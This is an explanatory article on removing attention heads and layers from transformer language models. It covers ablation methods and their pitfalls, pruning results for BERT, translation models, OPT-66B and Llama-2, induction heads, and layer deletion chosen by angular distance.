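# Removing attention heads and layers from large language models, and what it shows about their roles

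## What is removed, and what could a harmless removal mean?

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which consist of a few dozen layers of the same design, each containing a set of small parallel units called attention heads. Since at least 2019, researchers have removed heads and whole layers from trained models and measured what the models could still do. The losses were often small. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted up to roughly half of the layers of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed.

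Harmless removals are useful to engineers because a smaller model needs less memory and runs faster. They are harder to interpret as evidence of what the removed parts do. A part that can be removed without loss may do nothing. It may also do something that another part already does, that another part takes over after the removal, that the test didn't require, or that has too small an effect to change an answer. A single accuracy score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

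### Heads, sublayers, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then takes its input from this vector ("reads") and adds its output back to it ("writes"). The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own.

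Each layer has two sublayers. The first is attention, where the heads work in parallel. Each head computes a value vector for every token, mixes the value vectors of the current and earlier tokens using a set of weights (the attention pattern), and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the current token's stream. Heads are therefore the parts that move information from one token to another. The second sublayer is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

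Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking its heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. Removing a head therefore means dropping one term from that sum.

The same holds one level up. If x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f stands for everything the layer computes (with different weights in each layer), then

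x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)).

Inside f, the feed-forward sublayer reads the stream after the heads have added to it, so f(x) = attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x)). Unrolled over a model of L layers, the update becomes a long sum:

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1)).

The model uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

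This additive form is why a deletion does not break the model outright. Suppose the layers formed a plain chain, x(l+1) = f(x(l)). Each layer would then receive only what the previous one produced, and cutting a link would feed the next layer numbers of a kind it had no training on. In a transformer the old vector passes through in any case. Delete layer l−1, and layer l simply receives x(l−1):

x(l+1) = x(l−1) + f(x(l−1)).

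That vector has the right length and still holds all earlier contributions. It lacks one term.

The terms in the stream are not independent, because each layer's output feeds the layers after it. Deleting one therefore creates a mismatch that carries through the later layers. Gromov and colleagues note that a model could lose almost any one term if the terms were numerous and independent. They expected the damage from a deletion to be small only where the vector changes little from one layer to the next, and smaller for deep layers than for shallow ones, since fewer layers follow. Layer normalisation also rescales the stream before each sublayer processes it, so removing one term changes the relative weight of all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out to simplify the mathematics. Although the stream is a sum, each term's effect on the answer is only approximately additive.

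### Switching off, cutting out and retraining

Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output, while the model runs, without changing the weights. Structured pruning permanently removes whole components, such as heads or layers, while unstructured pruning deletes individual weights across the network.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used both ablation and structured pruning. For ablation, they multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, 1 to keep the head and 0 to silence it. A masked head still takes computing time. When they cut half of the heads out of BERT, an early language model, it processed up to 17.5% more examples per second, but only when it handled many examples at once. Setting a head's mask to 0 gives the same answers as cutting the head out, so pruning with no further training can serve as evidence about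 the original model, as ablation can.

After deleting layers, Gromov and colleagues "healed" the shortened models by training them briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Healing improved question answering modestly and next-token prediction greatly. Without healing, as more layers were deleted, the prediction error rose to the level of random guessing at about the point where question-answering scores collapsed. With healing, the error rose slowly and steadily past that point.

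Healing, however, changes the model, and the remaining layers may have learned to do some of what the deleted ones did. A good score after healing is therefore evidence that the shorter network can do the task, but rather weak evidence that the deleted layers contributed nothing to it before. Results with and without healing need to be interpreted separately, even when they come from the same experiment.

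### What goes into the gap

Ablation sounds like subtraction, but something always has to stand where the component's output stood. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts it, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Three replacements are common:

- zero ablation writes a vector of zeros
- mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of inputs
- resample ablation writes the output that the component produced on some other input, picked at random

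All three remove the component's information about the current input, but they replace its output with different things, and zero is the most problematic replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. If a head adds roughly the same large vector to the stream on every text, training fits all later weights to streams that contain this vector. Setting the head to zero then produces a stream that no text ever produced, and the later layers may compute nonsense from it even if the head carried no useful information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers, and reports that zero ablation required keeping more components for the same performance.

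Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage in two. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or treat it in a way that it treated no training input. To estimate the share of each, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. A constant holds no information about the input, so whatever extra damage zeroing causes must be spoofing. (Random replacements cannot beat the best constant either: their average damage is an average over constants.)

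They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. In this one small model and narrow task, most of the apparent importance of a typical component under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

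A harmless zero ablation is not quite safe evidence that a component is unnecessary, because zeroing can understate the damage from a removal as well as exaggerate it. In a reverse test, *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components it had identified as necessary for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled outputs. Zeroing also deletes the components that push against the answer, which makes the remaining ones look better able to produce it than they are.

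Mean and resample ablation remove what varies between inputs and preserve what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. This helps isolate a narrow task from general grammar processing, but it also means that a head that makes the same contribution to every input will look as if it made none.

### Five explanations in one example

Suppose a model answers every question on a test correctly, and the logit of the right answer is always 4 points higher than that of its nearest rival. Researchers call this margin the logit difference, but we will call it the lead. For accuracy, an answer counts as correct whenever the lead is above zero. We say head A "writes 3" if its output adds 3 points to the lead, and removing A means setting its output to zero. This example leaves out normalisation and spoofing.

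| Explanation | What the heads write | Lead without A | Accuracy lost | Test that gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idle | A writes 0 | 4 | none | none of the tests below changes anything |
| 2. Redundant | A and B each write 3; a later step passes on only the larger | 4 | none | remove A and B together: the lead falls to 1 |
| 3. Self-repair | A writes 3; C writes 3 only when A is missing | 4 | none | watch C: its output goes from 0 to 3 |
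| 4. Specialised | A writes 5 on one input in a hundred, otherwise 0 | 4 on 99 inputs, −1 on one | 1 point | choose inputs of the rare kind: accuracy falls from 100% to 0 |
| 5. Small contributor | A always writes 2 | 2 | none | measure the lead instead of accuracy |

**The idle head.** The obvious reading of a harmless removal is that the head does nothing, and in this case it is correct. It is also the hardest explanation to establish, because it is a claim about every possible input and every combination of other removals. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that ablation results hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment. In practice, researchers call a head idle when tests for the other explanations find no support for them.

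In the redundant pair, heads A and B feed a later step that adds 3 points to the lead, whether it receives input from A, B or both. The rest of the model adds 1 point. Removing either head alone therefore leaves the lead at 4 points, but removing both lowers it to 1. If the contributions of A and B simply added up, removing A would lower the lead by 3 points, so this kind of redundancy needs a step that does more than add, such as a feed-forward sublayer. Accuracy stays the same even when both heads are removed, so the joint removal shows an effect only if the lead is measured too.

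Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that methods which remove one part at a time will systematically miss such causes. Michel and colleagues were quicker to draw a conclusion, and classed a head as redundant given the rest of the model if the score without it was comparable to the full score. Four of the five heads in the table would pass that test, and the fifth would come close.

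Removing heads together reveals overlap in real models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token and pick up what followed it. Replacing the outputs of a model's five clearest induction heads with their means destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, doing the same to a whole group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1%, while doing it to an equally large set drawn from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%. It is hard to know which heads to remove together, because Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and many more groups of three.

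**The stand-in.** Removing both A and C leaves a lead of 1, the same as removing the redundant pair. Joint removal therefore shows that A has a substitute, but not whether the substitute was already active before A was removed. The substitutes' outputs do show this, since B writes 3 both before and after A is removed, whereas C goes from 0 to 3.

Even this reading may be too simple, because a deletion compares only two states, A fully present and A fully absent. C could be a switch that comes on when A fails, or it could always write 3 minus whatever A writes. Under both rules, C writes 0 with A present and 3 with A gone. The rules give different results if A runs at half strength and writes 1.5. Under the second rule, C also writes 1.5 and the lead stays at 4, while a switch that has not yet tripped leaves C at 0 and the lead at 2.5.

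Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran graded interventions of this sort on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. They worked with units finer than heads, mostly single neurons. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the upstream change, 52 of them in the opposite direction. On their account, the apparent repair comes from an opposing effect that was already present in the intact model. Case 3 is still possible, but a jump in C's output after a deletion is no longer enough to prove it.

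In the specialist case, the other parts favour a wrong answer by 1 point on the rare input, and A's 5 points turn that into a lead of 4 for the right answer. Without A, the model fails on that input and nowhere else. Accuracy falls from 100% to 99%, which most people would attribute to noise, and the average lead falls only from 4 to 3.95. If the test contains no inputs of the rare kind, removing A has no measured effect. An experimenter can see the whole effect by ranking a broad collection of texts by how much A writes on each, then testing on the highest-ranked texts.

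Michel and colleagues warned that their first results held only for specific and rather small test sets. They repeated the removals on a second test set for each of their two models and found that the effects of removing a given head were correlated across the two sets, at above 0.5. This is only partly reassuring, because the second sets, though drawn from different sources, posed the same two tasks, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

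A harmless removal could mean that the head makes only a small contribution. If the right answer leads by 4 points and head A supplies 2 of them, removing A halves the lead but leaves accuracy at 100%. Removing a second head of the same size cuts the lead to 0, a tie. A long series of removals that are each harmless on their own can therefore add up to a collapse in accuracy.

For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the lead over accuracy for exploratory work. Many components usually contribute to an answer. Accuracy can make real contributors look unimportant because none of them crosses the threshold alone, or make one look decisive because it happened to push the total across. The lead can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the rival's fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately. The choice of ablation also matters. Because A always writes 2, mean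 ablation would replace its output with the same value, so the lead would stay at 4 and A would appear to contribute nothing.

A real head may not fit a single row of the table. It may have a substitute on common inputs but none on rare ones. Removing it together with its substitute on an ordinary test will then reveal part of what it does, and removing it alone on a test chosen for the rare inputs will reveal the rest. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of work on head ablation, make the general point that if the effect of removing A depends on whether B is present, then importance is not a property of A alone.

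## How many attention heads can be removed?

Published estimates of the share of a model's heads that can be removed range from about a fifth to more than four fifths. Much of the spread comes from how the experimenters chose the heads and whether they retrained the rest of the model, though the models and tests also differ.

### One head at a time

The early evidence comes from Michel and colleagues, who studied two models. One translates English into French using the original 2017 transformer design, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation. It has 96 heads in the encoder, 96 in the decoder, and 96 that give the decoder access to the source sentence (encoder-decoder attention). The other is BERT-base, which has 144 heads and was fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

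The first experiment removed one head at a time by setting its mask to 0. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) when removed, and four of those removals raised it. The largest loss from removing any one head was 0.53 points, and the largest gain was 0.24. With 96 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce about one false positive, so the true count may be slightly lower than eight.

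The next experiment kept a single head in one layer and removed the others in that layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For most layers, this had little effect on performance. In BERT, accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. In the translation model, keeping only the best head in the last encoder-decoder layer lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the full score. The drop was 1.55 BLEU for the encoder-decoder layer before it and 1.31 for the first encoder layer.

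These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Michel and colleagues chose the best head using the same test set on which they reported results. When they used separate test sets for the two steps, the 13.56-point loss became 18.89 points, and half of the translation model's attention layers showed a significant change. BERT's results barely changed. Each test reduced only one layer to a single head, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could run with one head in every layer.

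### Ranking heads by importance

There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by an importance score and removed them from the bottom up. For head h with mask ξ(h), the score is

I(h) = average over examples x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ(h)|,

where L(x) is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is on example x. The derivative gives the rate at which the loss would change if the head's output shrank a little. Taking its absolute value prevents the examples on which a head helps from cancelling those on which it does harm. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss at that output. One forward and one backward pass over the data therefore yields the scores of all heads at once, where single removals would need a separate test run for each head.

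The score uses the slope of the loss at a head's full strength to estimate the effect of removing the head. Like the lead, it can detect a head whose contribution is too small to change accuracy. But it can also overlook a redundant head. If a later step passes on only the larger of two contributions, slightly weakening the smaller one doesn't change the loss.

Michel and colleagues removed the heads with the lowest scores first, in steps of 10% of all heads. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable damage, but performance fell sharply after that. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave worse results, probably because most of those effects were too small to tell from noise.

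The paper's appendix reports higher figures for BERT on other tasks. Up to 60% of heads could be removed together without noticeable damage on a sentiment test, and 50% on tests of grammatical acceptability and paraphrase. These are the highest shares the paper supports for joint removal, so it gives no basis for a figure of 70 to 90%. Only the single removals gave a figure that high, with 88 of 96 encoder heads (92%) making no significant difference when removed one at a time. Kadem and Zheng cite the paper as evidence that a majority of heads can be removed without catastrophic loss, but Michel and colleagues conclude that the majority must be kept to avoid such a loss.

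Two further experiments help to explain the pattern. When each type of attention was pruned separately, removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations, but the encoder or the decoder could lose 80% of its self-attention heads and the model still scored around 30 BLEU. The second experiment pruned a smaller German-to-English model at successive stages of training. In the first two passes over the training data, the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, whichever heads they were. From about the tenth pass, up to 40% of heads could be removed while the model kept 85 to 90% of its score. Most heads therefore mattered about equally at the start, and some became dispensable during training.

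### Pruning while the model retrains

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that many more heads could be removed. They studied translation from English into Russian, German and French, using a smaller transformer whose encoder has 48 heads in six layers, and first examined what the heads do.

To find the heads worth examining, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the predicted token and works backwards, dividing it among the components in proportion to their contributions. In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the others. The attention patterns of these heads suggested three roles:

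- Positional heads attend to a neighbouring token. To qualify, a head had to give its highest attention weight to the same relative position, such as the token just before, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads link words that stand in a grammatical relation. A head qualified if it found the related word at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always guesses the most common distance. The best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the rule.
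- A rare-word head in the first layer attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon one.

To find out whether the remaining heads mattered, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns and that doesn't depend on the input. They wanted training to close as many gates as possible. The natural penalty is the number of gates that are not zero (the L0 norm), but a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random during training, drawing it from a distribution that can land on exactly 0 or exactly 1, and penalised the probability that it was open:

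total loss = translation loss + λ × sum over heads of P(gate ≠ 0).

A larger λ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up either open or shut, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. Pruning started from a fully trained model and continued training the encoder along with its gates. The decoder's weights stayed fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the lost heads.

Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 attention heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on English-to-Russian translation. On the easier subtitle data, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25. That left four heads across six layers, so at least two layers had no attention heads.

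Heads with a recognisable role were removed last. An encoder cut to 17 heads still had heads performing every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. (Kadem and Zheng cite the paper for the claim that positional heads are among the least important, but the paper found the opposite.) As more heads were removed, some functions moved to other heads. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well. Unlike self-repair, this shift comes from further training, during which the remaining heads learned new functions.

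Voita and colleagues then put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder, and compared each pruned model with one that had the same number of heads in each layer but was trained from random weights.

| Heads kept, of 144 | BLEU when pruned from the full model | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
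| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

At the smaller sizes, the pruned models scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher. Voita and colleagues infer that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few of them. If so, a head that can be removed from the finished model may still have been useful during training, as one of many candidates for a role. Pruning again removed the encoder's heads first, and the encoder-decoder heads were the hardest to remove, which agrees with Michel and colleagues.

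The two papers' counts differ for two reasons. Voita and colleagues used training to search for a good set of heads, while Michel and colleagues relied on a single ranking. Voita and colleagues also let the encoder adapt as heads were removed. As with healing, their result shows how few heads can be enough for the task, but it is much weaker evidence of what the 38 removed heads did in the original model. Michel and colleagues' lower count of removable heads is better evidence of that, because they did not change the remaining weights.

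### Retraining and the choice of heads in 2026

A more recent comparison on BERT shows that much may depend on retraining. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, grouped heads with similar attention patterns, kept the most important head in each group, and briefly fine-tuned the smaller model. On a five-way sentiment test, BERT-large scored 53.3% with 15% of its 384 heads, compared with 56.8% with all of them. BERT-base scored 51.0% with 18% of its heads, compared with 53.6% with all of them.

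The rival methods were given the same number of heads to keep. Two that picked heads without retraining the other weights scored about 31% with BERT-large, not far above the 20% expected from random guessing. These methods also kept different heads, so the whole difference can't be attributed to retraining. Retraining doesn't guarantee a good score either. A third rival trained the weights and the gates together and still averaged only 32.2%, though only some of its runs collapsed.

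The methods agreed little on which heads to keep. In a typical run with BERT-base, the method of Livertovsky and colleagues and its closest competitor each kept 26 of the 144 heads, and 11 were the same. Their average accuracies were 51.0% and 48.4%. With milder pruning, each kept 69 heads and 36 were the same, while two random selections of that size would share about 33. One method favoured the middle layers and the other the last ones. A head's survival after pruning and retraining is therefore weak evidence that the model needed that particular head.

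### Seventy per cent of OPT-66B

The highest well-known count of heads removed without retraining comes from OPT-66B, a much larger open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads in 64 layers. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) pruned it in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. They tested it on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. Removing the heads one by one would have taken too long, so they ranked them by Michel and colleagues' gradient score and removed the lowest-ranked first, in steps of 10%.

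Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were removed. On two tasks, accuracy with no examples in the prompt was higher at that point than in the full model. A much smaller share of the feed-forward sublayers could be removed, about 20% when the prompt had no examples and 10% when it had some.

The 70% figure comes from ranking the heads separately for each task and each number of examples, but a shared ranking also worked fairly well. Bansal and colleagues averaged the importance scores over all 14 tasks and used the averages to remove 70% of the heads together with 20% of the feed-forward sublayers. Average accuracy without examples fell by 5 percentage points, though the average can hide a larger loss on a single task. They also tested, on three tasks, rankings taken from a single other task, and these were less reliable. When they removed up to 50% of the heads, it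 hardly mattered which task the ranking came from. At 70%, accuracy fell sharply on two commonsense tests, COPA and Winogrande, when the ranking came from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD had a 71% overlap with COPA's and a 76% overlap with Winogrande's, so the minority of important heads that differed between tasks still had a large effect. One reduced version of OPT-66B can therefore be used for many tasks with about 70% of its heads removed and a modest average loss of accuracy, if the ranking takes all of those tasks into account. If the ranking comes from only one task, removing about half is a safer limit for the others.

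It is unclear whether newer models can lose as many heads. Bansal and colleagues interpreted their result as a sign that large models of the time were undertrained. If so, models trained on more text may leave fewer heads unused. The task may also affect how many heads can be removed. Among these experiments without retraining, translation was the only task that required the model to write whole sentences, and it allowed the fewest removals. However, the models differ too much to attribute that to the task alone.

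### When a few heads matter a great deal

A model can lose many heads and still depend heavily on a few. Bansal and colleagues looked for induction heads in OPT-66B by feeding it repeated sequences of random tokens. They scored every head on prefix matching, which means finding the token that followed the current one last time, and on copying, which means making that token more probable. Only a small set of heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, scored highly on both. When they removed heads from least to most important, the model kept most of its total prefix-matching score after losing 20% of heads, and the score fell steeply only after 40%. Heads that are good at prefix matching therefore tend to be important for ordinary tasks. Copying scores fell steadily from the first removals, so many unimportant heads could also copy.

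That result is an overlap between two rankings. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested the connection directly, using mean ablation to remove the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from two newer models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt contained ten four-letter strings, each labelled by whether it repeated a pair of letters (as in "Q A Q A"), and the model had to label another string.

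Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 91.3% with all its heads. Removing 1% of them, about ten induction heads, lowered it to 59.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it to 85.9%. Removing 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 51.5% for induction heads and 79.7% for random heads. In InternLM2-20B, removing 1% of heads lowered accuracy by 14.7 points for induction heads and 1.2 points for random heads.

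Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that came right after earlier tokens similar to the current one. Doing this to the same 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%. Most of the damage therefore came from losing this one attention pattern, which links the heads' importance to their behaviour far more closely than removal alone could.

On ordinary language tasks, removing these heads mainly reduced how much the models gained from examples. In a test of whether sentences are subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads cut the gain from ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On nearly all tasks, accuracy fell more with examples than without them, so an experimenter who tested only without examples might have counted these heads as dispensable.

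Removing even one head can severely damage a model's performance. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed heads one at a time in four layers of each of four open models, then tested the models on 500 mathematics problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Most removals did little harm, but in three of the models, removing one first-layer head brought accuracy close to zero.

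They did not investigate why. Every later layer may rely on what the head does. The zeros that replaced its output may also have disrupted later layers by giving them misleading input, an effect called spoofing. Repeating the removal with the head's mean output would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, an average over many heads would hide a result like this one.

### When accuracy rises

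Nguyen and colleagues were more interested in removals that improved accuracy. In the smallest model, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. They concluded that some heads contribute redundant or even harmful information.

The evidence that some heads hurt performance is weaker than it looks, because the reported result is the best among many heads, measured on the same problems used to find it. The model has 12 heads per layer, so removing one head at a time from four layers gives 48 altered versions. The 500 problems are spread over seven subjects. Any small change to a model will turn some borderline answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so the best of 48 versions will nearly always beat the original on some subject.

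Their figures for layer 21 of the same model show a related problem. On geometry, the intact model scored 49%, and all 12 single-head removals matched or beat it. On algebra, it scored 91%, and only one of the 12 removals did better. The intact model may have happened to do badly on this small set of geometry problems, which would make almost any change look like an improvement. It is also possible that all but one of the heads in that layer interfere with geometry, but chance is the simpler explanation.

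Nguyen and colleagues also trained a selector that picks a head to remove for each question, and it did well on new problems. But they compared it with random sampling from the intact model, not with that model's most probable answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing heads.

Better evidence that removal can help comes from outside language models. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They suppressed each of the encoder's 144 heads in turn, by cutting its attention to the image to a tenth of its weight, and noted which suppressions improved the search for pictures. The best single suppression raised average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%, and suppressing all the apparently harmful heads together raised it to 82.5%. On a separate test set that wasn't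 used to choose the heads, the same combination raised recall from 81.1% to 82.6%. The gain fell from 2.6 points to 1.5, as one would expect when heads are chosen for their results on the first set.

Whether a head is harmful depends on the task. Lin and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for the best combination of heads to remove, using a small sample of everyday images. On another benchmark, the resulting model got better at finding natural images, from 74.8% to 77.4%, but worse at finding other kinds, from 17.1% to 14.6%. At least some of the heads that hurt performance on natural images were apparently useful for the other kinds.

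### When heads share keys and values

In the older models each head is a self-contained unit with its own values. It also computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it can attend to, and the match between query and keys sets the attention pattern. OPT-66B's heads are of this kind. Many newer models, including Llama-3-8B, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values:

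- ordinary head h: output(h) = pattern(query h, key h) × value h × output matrix h
- head h in group g: output(h) = pattern(query h, key g) × value g × output matrix h

When attention heads share key and value matrices, setting one head's output to zero still removes exactly one term from the sum in the residual stream, so ablation works as before. However, removing a head saves fewer parameters. In a layer with 32 heads in groups of four, removing one head frees its query and output matrices, but the key and value matrices have to stay because the other three heads in the group still use them. The model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while generating text, and this store shrinks only when an entire group is removed.

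Two heads in a group share the same values, so if they attend to the same token, they retrieve the same vector and differ only in how they write it to the residual stream. Such heads may compensate for one another's removal more easily than heads with separate values, which would make removing a single head look more harmless than removing the group. To learn what the shared keys and values contribute, a researcher has to remove the whole group.

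The importance score of a group of heads can differ from the sum of the heads' scores. If one mask controls four heads, the derivative for that mask is the sum of the four heads' derivatives, which can have opposite signs. Two heads that push the loss in opposite directions can therefore each score highly while their group scores close to zero.

Crosbie and Shutova removed single heads from Llama-3-8B, and they say it remains unclear how grouped-query attention affects the circuits they studied or whether induction heads form differently under it. Counts of removable heads are not directly comparable between models with and without grouped-query attention. Removing 70% of OPT-66B's heads also removes 70% of its keys and values, but a model with grouped-query attention could lose the same share of heads and keep all its keys and values.

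## How many layers can be removed?

Removing a whole layer avoids the complication of shared keys and values, since all of the layer's heads go at once. It also removes much more of the model, including the layer's feed-forward sublayer. The models in this section have 32 to 80 layers, few enough to test each layer alone, but there are about 848 million ways to choose 10 layers out of 40. Researchers therefore pick layers using scores that take little compute, most of which measure how much a layer changes the residual stream.

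### Choosing a block by its angle

Gromov and colleagues looked for a run of neighbouring layers across which the stream hardly changes direction. Their method has five steps:

1. Decide how many layers to remove, n.
2. Run the model on a sample of text. For every possible starting layer l, compare x(l), the vector that enters layer l, with x(l+n), the vector that enters the layer n places further on.
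3. Find the starting layer for which the two vectors are closest on average.
4. Delete the n layers from that point on, and pass the vector that used to enter the first of them straight to the next surviving layer.
5. If necessary, heal the model with a little further training.

The comparison in step 2 uses the angular distance:

d(x(l), x(l+n)) = (1/π) × arccos[ x(l)·x(l+n) / (|x(l)| |x(l+n)|) ].

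The fraction in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Gromov and colleagues measured it only at the last token of each text. In these models, a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text.

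Layers with similar inputs and outputs can still add a good deal to the stream. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.95, the angle between them is 0.318 radians, or 18.2 degrees, and dividing 0.318 by π gives a distance of only 0.10. But to turn a vector by 18.2 degrees, the layers in between must add something at least 31% as long as the vector, because the sine of 18.2 degrees is 0.31.

The distance across a whole block can differ from the sum of the distances across its layers. If one layer turns the vector by 10 degrees and the next turns it back, the distance across the pair is 0, even though each layer changed the vector. Removing neighbouring layers also leaves only one place where a layer receives an unfamiliar input, so Gromov and colleagues expected scattered removals to work less well. The older *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) found instead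 that dropping every other layer was hard to beat and that dropping consecutive layers was harmful. However, its models had been trained with layers missing at random, so they had learned to work with single layers missing.

For the healing step, Gromov and colleagues used QLoRA, a low-memory form of fine-tuning that stores the original weights at 4-bit precision and trains small added matrices. They put these matrices in the feed-forward sublayers. They trained each model for 5,000 steps, with 16 texts per step. The texts were 2,048 tokens long for the smaller models, for a total of 164 million tokens, and 4,096 tokens long for models with 13 billion parameters or more, for a total of 328 million.

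### A flat stretch, then a collapse

The main test was MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on many subjects, where guessing gives 25%. As the block of deleted layers grew, accuracy stayed almost flat, then fell abruptly to chance at a point that depended on the model.

| Model | Layers | Share removed when MMLU collapses | The same in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 32, 40, 80 | 45–55% | 14–18, 18–22, 36–44 |
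| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen (7B, 14B) | 32, 40 | 20% | 6, 8 |

BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, gave similar results. These models all date from 2023, and the share of layers they can lose varies too widely for one percentage to apply to language models in general. Gromov and colleagues noticed that larger, deeper models tolerated more pruning. They suggest that small models may have trained on more text relative to their size, which would leave them fewer unneeded parameters, or that having more layers lets a model lose more of them.

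The healed scores may be slightly too high. For three of the seven models, the standard size for the added matrices did more harm than good, so Gromov and colleagues tried several sizes and kept the one with the best MMLU accuracy.

The healed models showed no such threshold in text prediction. To compare models with different vocabularies, Gromov and colleagues divided the prediction loss by log V, the loss of a model that gives all V tokens the same probability (about 10.4 for Llama-2's 32,000 tokens). In Llama-2-70B, this normalized loss rose only slowly until at least 80% of the layers were removed.

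A healed model can predict text fairly well and still do no better than guessing on MMLU. MMLU accuracy is also misleading where it stays flat as layers are removed, because the model is getting steadily worse at predicting text. This steady decline fits the explanation that many layers make small contributions, but doesn't prove it.

### Can the last layer go?

Across most of the seven models, the smallest distances were between deep layers, but blocks that included the final layer had distances close to the maximum. Gromov and colleagues concluded that one should never drop the final layer.

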